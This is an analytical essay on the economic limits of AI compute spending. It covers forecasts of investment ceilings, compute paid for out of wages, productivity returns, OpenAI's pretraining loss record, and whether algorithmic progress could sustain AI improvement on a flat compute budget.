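Several forecasters underestimated how much companies would be willing to spend. Carey thought $20 billion was the most a company could put into one experiment. Anthropic now spends almost twice that on compute each year, and each quarter the four largest hyperscalers invest more than $200 billion, which was Carey's ceiling for a government. But no company is known to have spent close to $20 billion on a single run, so that limit remains untested.

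Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast did better on spending. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra came close on both willingness to spend and the price of computing. But Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200%. This was the main reason the forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, a date the retrospective describes as no longer plausible. An accurate count of spending can still give a poor forecast of what AI will be able to do.

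The $1 billion forecast is for the start of 2027, which is only weeks away. Epoch AI's most likely reversion date is 2030, as is the date for the $60 billion and $140 billion projections. The $233 billion dates are 2032 and 2040. Developers will have to disclose more than they do now before these forecasts can be scored, since Epoch AI still knows of no training run larger than Grok 4's.

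## Could AI raise its own ceiling?

The count of doublings assumes that the world economy grows about 3% a year regardless of AI. But AI might speed up growth, take over work that now earns wages, or keep improving without much more money. Of these, faster growth would add the fewest doublings.

### What faster growth would add

Output growth affects the count only through k, the yearly growth of AI's share of output. The table shows how long capex takes to reach 10% of output, starting from $1 trillion in a world economy of $128 trillion. In one scenario, spending grows 168% a year, enough to quadruple compute annually. In the other, it grows at the present rate of 70%, or about 67% after inflation.

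| Growth of world output a year | Years left if compute quadruples yearly | Years left at the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 8.7 | no limit |

An economy growing 30% a year would double in under three years, compared with 23 years at today's rate. Yet if compute quadruples every year, that growth would delay reaching the ceiling by only ten months. The ceiling would be about $32 trillion when capex reaches it, instead of $14 trillion, but spending that grows 2.7-fold a year soon covers the difference. If spending grows at the industry's slower present pace, 30% economic growth nearly doubles the time left, because economic growth makes a large difference only when its rate is close to that of spending.

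Faster growth does more to make a large share bearable. If compute quadruples yearly, AI spending would take all of the economy's growth once it reached 1.8% of output with output growing 3% a year, 5.9% with output growing 10%, and 17.8% with output growing 30%. At 30% growth, spending on everything else could keep rising well after AI passed 10% of output. Anyone who chose a ceiling of 5% or 10% because a larger share would force cuts elsewhere would then have reason to choose a higher one.

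### Paying for compute out of wages

A better case for a higher ceiling doesn't need faster growth at all. If AI does work that employers now pay people to do, some of the wages could go to compute instead:

compute's share of output = w × f × p × q

Here w is labour's share of output, f the fraction of paid work that AI does, p the price of AI's work relative to the wage, and q the fraction of AI revenue that developers spend on compute. Suppose wages make up half of output, AI's work costs half the wage, and developers spend 58% of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Spending on compute could then reach 1% of output if AI did about 7% of all paid work, 5% if it did 34%, and 10% if it did 69%.

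The weak point is the price of AI's work, which competing developers would probably push down towards the cost of computing. That cost falls by about a third a year at the recent rate of hardware improvement. The same work would then bring in less money, and AI's share of output would shrink unless customers wanted far more of that work. Income would gradually shift to the work people still had to do themselves, as Baumol's theory of cost disease implies.

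*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the world economy, includes a feedback loop between investment and automation. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and algorithms. These determine "effective compute", the number of operations adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use them. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger fraction of tasks and supply more "digital workers" for each one. This raises output, and part of it is reinvested.

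*GATE* has no fixed maximum on the share of output that can go to AI. An imaginary "social planner" controls all saving and investment, and chooses the path that gives a typical person the most consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. The planner would give up a lot of consumption now if automation raised later consumption enough. So if AI can eventually do most work, 10% of output is not a natural limit.

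Unlike the planner, real investors receive only part of the benefit and don't know how much compute automation will take. The planner in the basic version foresees everything. Epoch AI added an optional setting for each problem. One makes the planner ignore some of the benefit that research brings to the rest of society, so it invests too little. The other makes the planner learn from results as they arrive, which Epoch AI expects to moderate investment. Even the basic version slows the build-up by making rapid expansion more expensive. But it leaves out shortages of training data, so it may be too optimistic about what investment can achieve.

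*GATE* also lets users choose whether displaced workers all move to tasks that AI can't do or all leave the workforce for good. Investors could do well in either case. If workers find other jobs, output grows and everyone has more to spend. If they don't, the owners of AI may collect what used to be wages, and capex could rise far beyond 1% of output in an economy that hardly grows. In that case, voters who have lost their wages might set the ceiling through politics.

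### Can the gains repay the investment?

*The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024), a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called $1 trillion of AI investment "a credible choke-point" unless productivity grew faster than the paper assumed. It supposed that digital companies make up a tenth of the economy and that their $1 trillion investment raises productivity in the other nine-tenths by 3%, about twice the usual yearly gain. That adds 2.7% to total output. For the companies to recover their $1 trillion, the economy has to produce $37 trillion if they capture the whole gain, and about $74 trillion if they capture half. The advanced economies together produced $75 trillion, just enough in the second case.

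AI capex has since come close to that sum, and forecasters expect it to be well above that in 2027. The test was too strict because it required the investment to pay for itself within a year. Repaying $1 trillion over five years at 5.75% interest, the rate on most of Anthropic's chip debt, takes $236 billion a year. If investors capture half of the gain in output, AI has to add $472 billion a year. In Martens's example, that is a productivity gain of 0.7%, excluding power and other running costs.

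Each further trillion dollars of annual capex needs another 0.7% of yearly productivity growth, however, and the economists Martens cites disagreed about whether AI can supply it. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT expected AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.5% over a decade, while economists at Goldman Sachs expected nearly 10%. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect fewer tasks and save less on each. Martens's abstract gives both estimates as yearly rates, which doesn't match the body of the paper. Spread evenly over ten years, the Goldman Sachs estimate would support capex of about $1.4 trillion a year in the advanced economies, and Acemoglu's about $70 billion. TrendForce forecasts that nine companies will spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, more than either estimate would support.

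Both estimates predate most of the rise in AI revenue. Revenue at the frontier companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* So Acemoglu's number, at least, now looks too low as a guide to what customers will pay. But world growth has not picked up. The IMF forecast in 2024 that output would grow 3.1% a year in the second half of the decade, and its latest forecast for 2026 is also 3.1%.

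The gains could come late, because companies that adopt a new technology first have to reorganise around it, which costs money and can lower measured productivity for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues called the resulting path a J-curve and suggested that AI would follow it. The gains could then arrive too late for lenders who expect their money back in five years.

Martens also considered a test that the economist William Nordhaus devised for a growth "singularity", the point where investment in information technology makes the whole economy accelerate. In US data from before generative AI, Nordhaus found that the shares of capital and of information capital were rising, but so slowly that any acceleration was at least a century away. AI's share is rising much faster, but Martens expected economic, political and social pressure to stop the rise before growth accelerated, unless AI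 became able to automate automation.

The paper projects that AI investment will reach $2.5 trillion in 2030. That is 1.7% of world GDP, not 7% as Martens writes; the 7% is its share of world investment. On its present trend, the industry would spend $2.5 trillion in 2028.

Rivalry could raise the ceiling even without any economic return. Martens points out that companies keep investing because they fear missing the opportunity. The United States and China also both regard AI as decisive for military power, and a government that believes this might pay for more compute than any market would support.

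### Getting more from each dollar

Algorithms and hardware can both reduce the amount of money that progress requires. If a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows by

spending growth × hardware gain × a

The retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's forecast put *a*, the yearly growth factor for algorithmic efficiency, at about 3. With physical compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold. After reversion, physical compute grows about 1.53-fold a year, so effective compute would still grow 4.6-fold if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. The logarithmic growth rate of effective compute would fall by about 40%, compared with 70% for physical compute.

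Faster hardware gains would allow more doublings of compute before spending reaches the ceiling. If AI helped engineers double the pace of improvement on a logarithmic scale, from 1.49-fold to 2.2-fold a year, industry capex would take 4.6 years to reach 10% of output instead of 2.7. Economic growth of 30% would add less time. But to sustain fourfold compute growth at a constant share of output, hardware would have to improve 3.9-fold a year, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build.

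### What OpenAI's loss record shows

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

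*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

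The comparison favors 2026 because the earlier period includes a long stall. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, despite coming out almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), forum commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. By gw's account, a model then incorporated two years of delayed research at once, around March 2026, and OpenAI could quickly train larger models on computing power it already had. On this reading, the jump came from ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute that will run out.

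Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. OpenAI's sample of test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress during the stall if OpenAI did not correct for it.

The record contains very little information about compute. It plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. The loss can't be converted into compute either, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor, the part of the loss that scale can't remove. Under the scaling law from 2022, a fourfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 by scale alone would then take 3 times the compute if the floor were zero, 17 times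 if it were 0.5, and about 60 times if it were 0.6.

If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, they would now use over 200 times its compute. That increase would account for the whole fall in loss at any of those floors, even without better algorithms. The stall is as much a problem for estimating compute from loss, because OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold during the stall's last two years.

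Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models useful. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of abilities rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading companies' closed models.

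A statement from Anthropic, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), is more direct evidence that models can improve without larger runs. Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That limit is a fifth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier, and would cost about $220 million at rental prices. A commenter on the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

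Yet Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and even dozens of such runs would account for a small part of that. Better algorithms have made a model's abilities depend less on the size of its training run, but Anthropic has kept buying several times more compute each year.

### Experiments need compute too

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, in proportion on a logarithmic scale. If fourfold compute growth a year has supported threefold algorithmic gains, then 1.53-fold growth would support gains of only 1.4-fold. Effective compute would then grow 2.1-fold a year after reversion, compared with 4.6-fold if algorithmic progress stayed constant. Whether better algorithms can overcome the ceiling depends largely on which of these two rates is closer to the truth.

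Some algorithms also need large runs to be useful. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and each year's public text from 2019 to 2025. The newer text gave the same test results with a twelfth of the compute, and the newer methods did so with a little over a quarter. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

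That is well below threefold, but these runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute. Patel and Han think research on methods mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across many chips. Such research would be worth much less to a developer whose budget had stopped growing. Better text may matter less for large models, which can absorb poor data along with the good. Where it does matter, AI might speed up the search for better text, because automated researchers could test many selections.

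Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, improvements in AI produce further improvements faster than new ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates, whereas if r is below 1, progress gradually stalls. Estimates of r from recent years are too high for predicting which will happen, because developers were also using more compute in their training runs, which made new algorithms look better than they would have on the previous year's compute.

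Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the 2026 algorithms are run on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson regards the difference as small, but on a logarithmic scale it cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. That wouldn't matter if r were 2, but it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

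There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more compute. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold. After reading METR's investigation of the company, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. But the company's compute spending grew almost fivefold over the preceding year, so we can't tell from its experience what the same AI researchers would achieve with a flat budget.

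### Observations that should change minds

Economic growth can't yet show whether AI investment is paying for itself. Capex is 0.8% of world output. If investors are repaid over five years and capture half of the gain, each year's investment has to add only about 0.4% to output to pay for itself, which is too little to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation in growth. With capex at 5% of output, it would have to add 2.4%. If the world economy were still growing 3% a year at that point, the right conclusion would be that AI isn't paying for itself through growth.

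Those who believe in a higher ceiling could still argue that money once spent on wages was funding AI, but AI revenue would then have to be very large. If compute spending reached 5% of output at Anthropic's present ratio of compute spending to revenue, AI revenue would be about $11 trillion a year, roughly a hundred times what Anthropic and OpenAI now take in together. Labour's share of income would probably be falling too. If revenue began growing more slowly than capex long before then, the case for a higher ceiling would be much weaker. Those who believe in a ceiling near 1% should abandon that view if capex goes well past that level while the hyperscalers' cash flow recovers enough to cover it.

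Developers could supply the missing evidence on algorithms now. Davidson wants them to publish how well each year's algorithms perform on the previous year's compute. If most of the gain remains, a limit on spending would slow AI much less than the count of doublings suggests. If most of it disappears, those who expect software alone to sustain progress should expect a slowdown soon after spending levels off. A harder test would be a year in which a leading developer's total compute, including what it uses for experiments, stayed flat, but no leading developer has had such a year recently.
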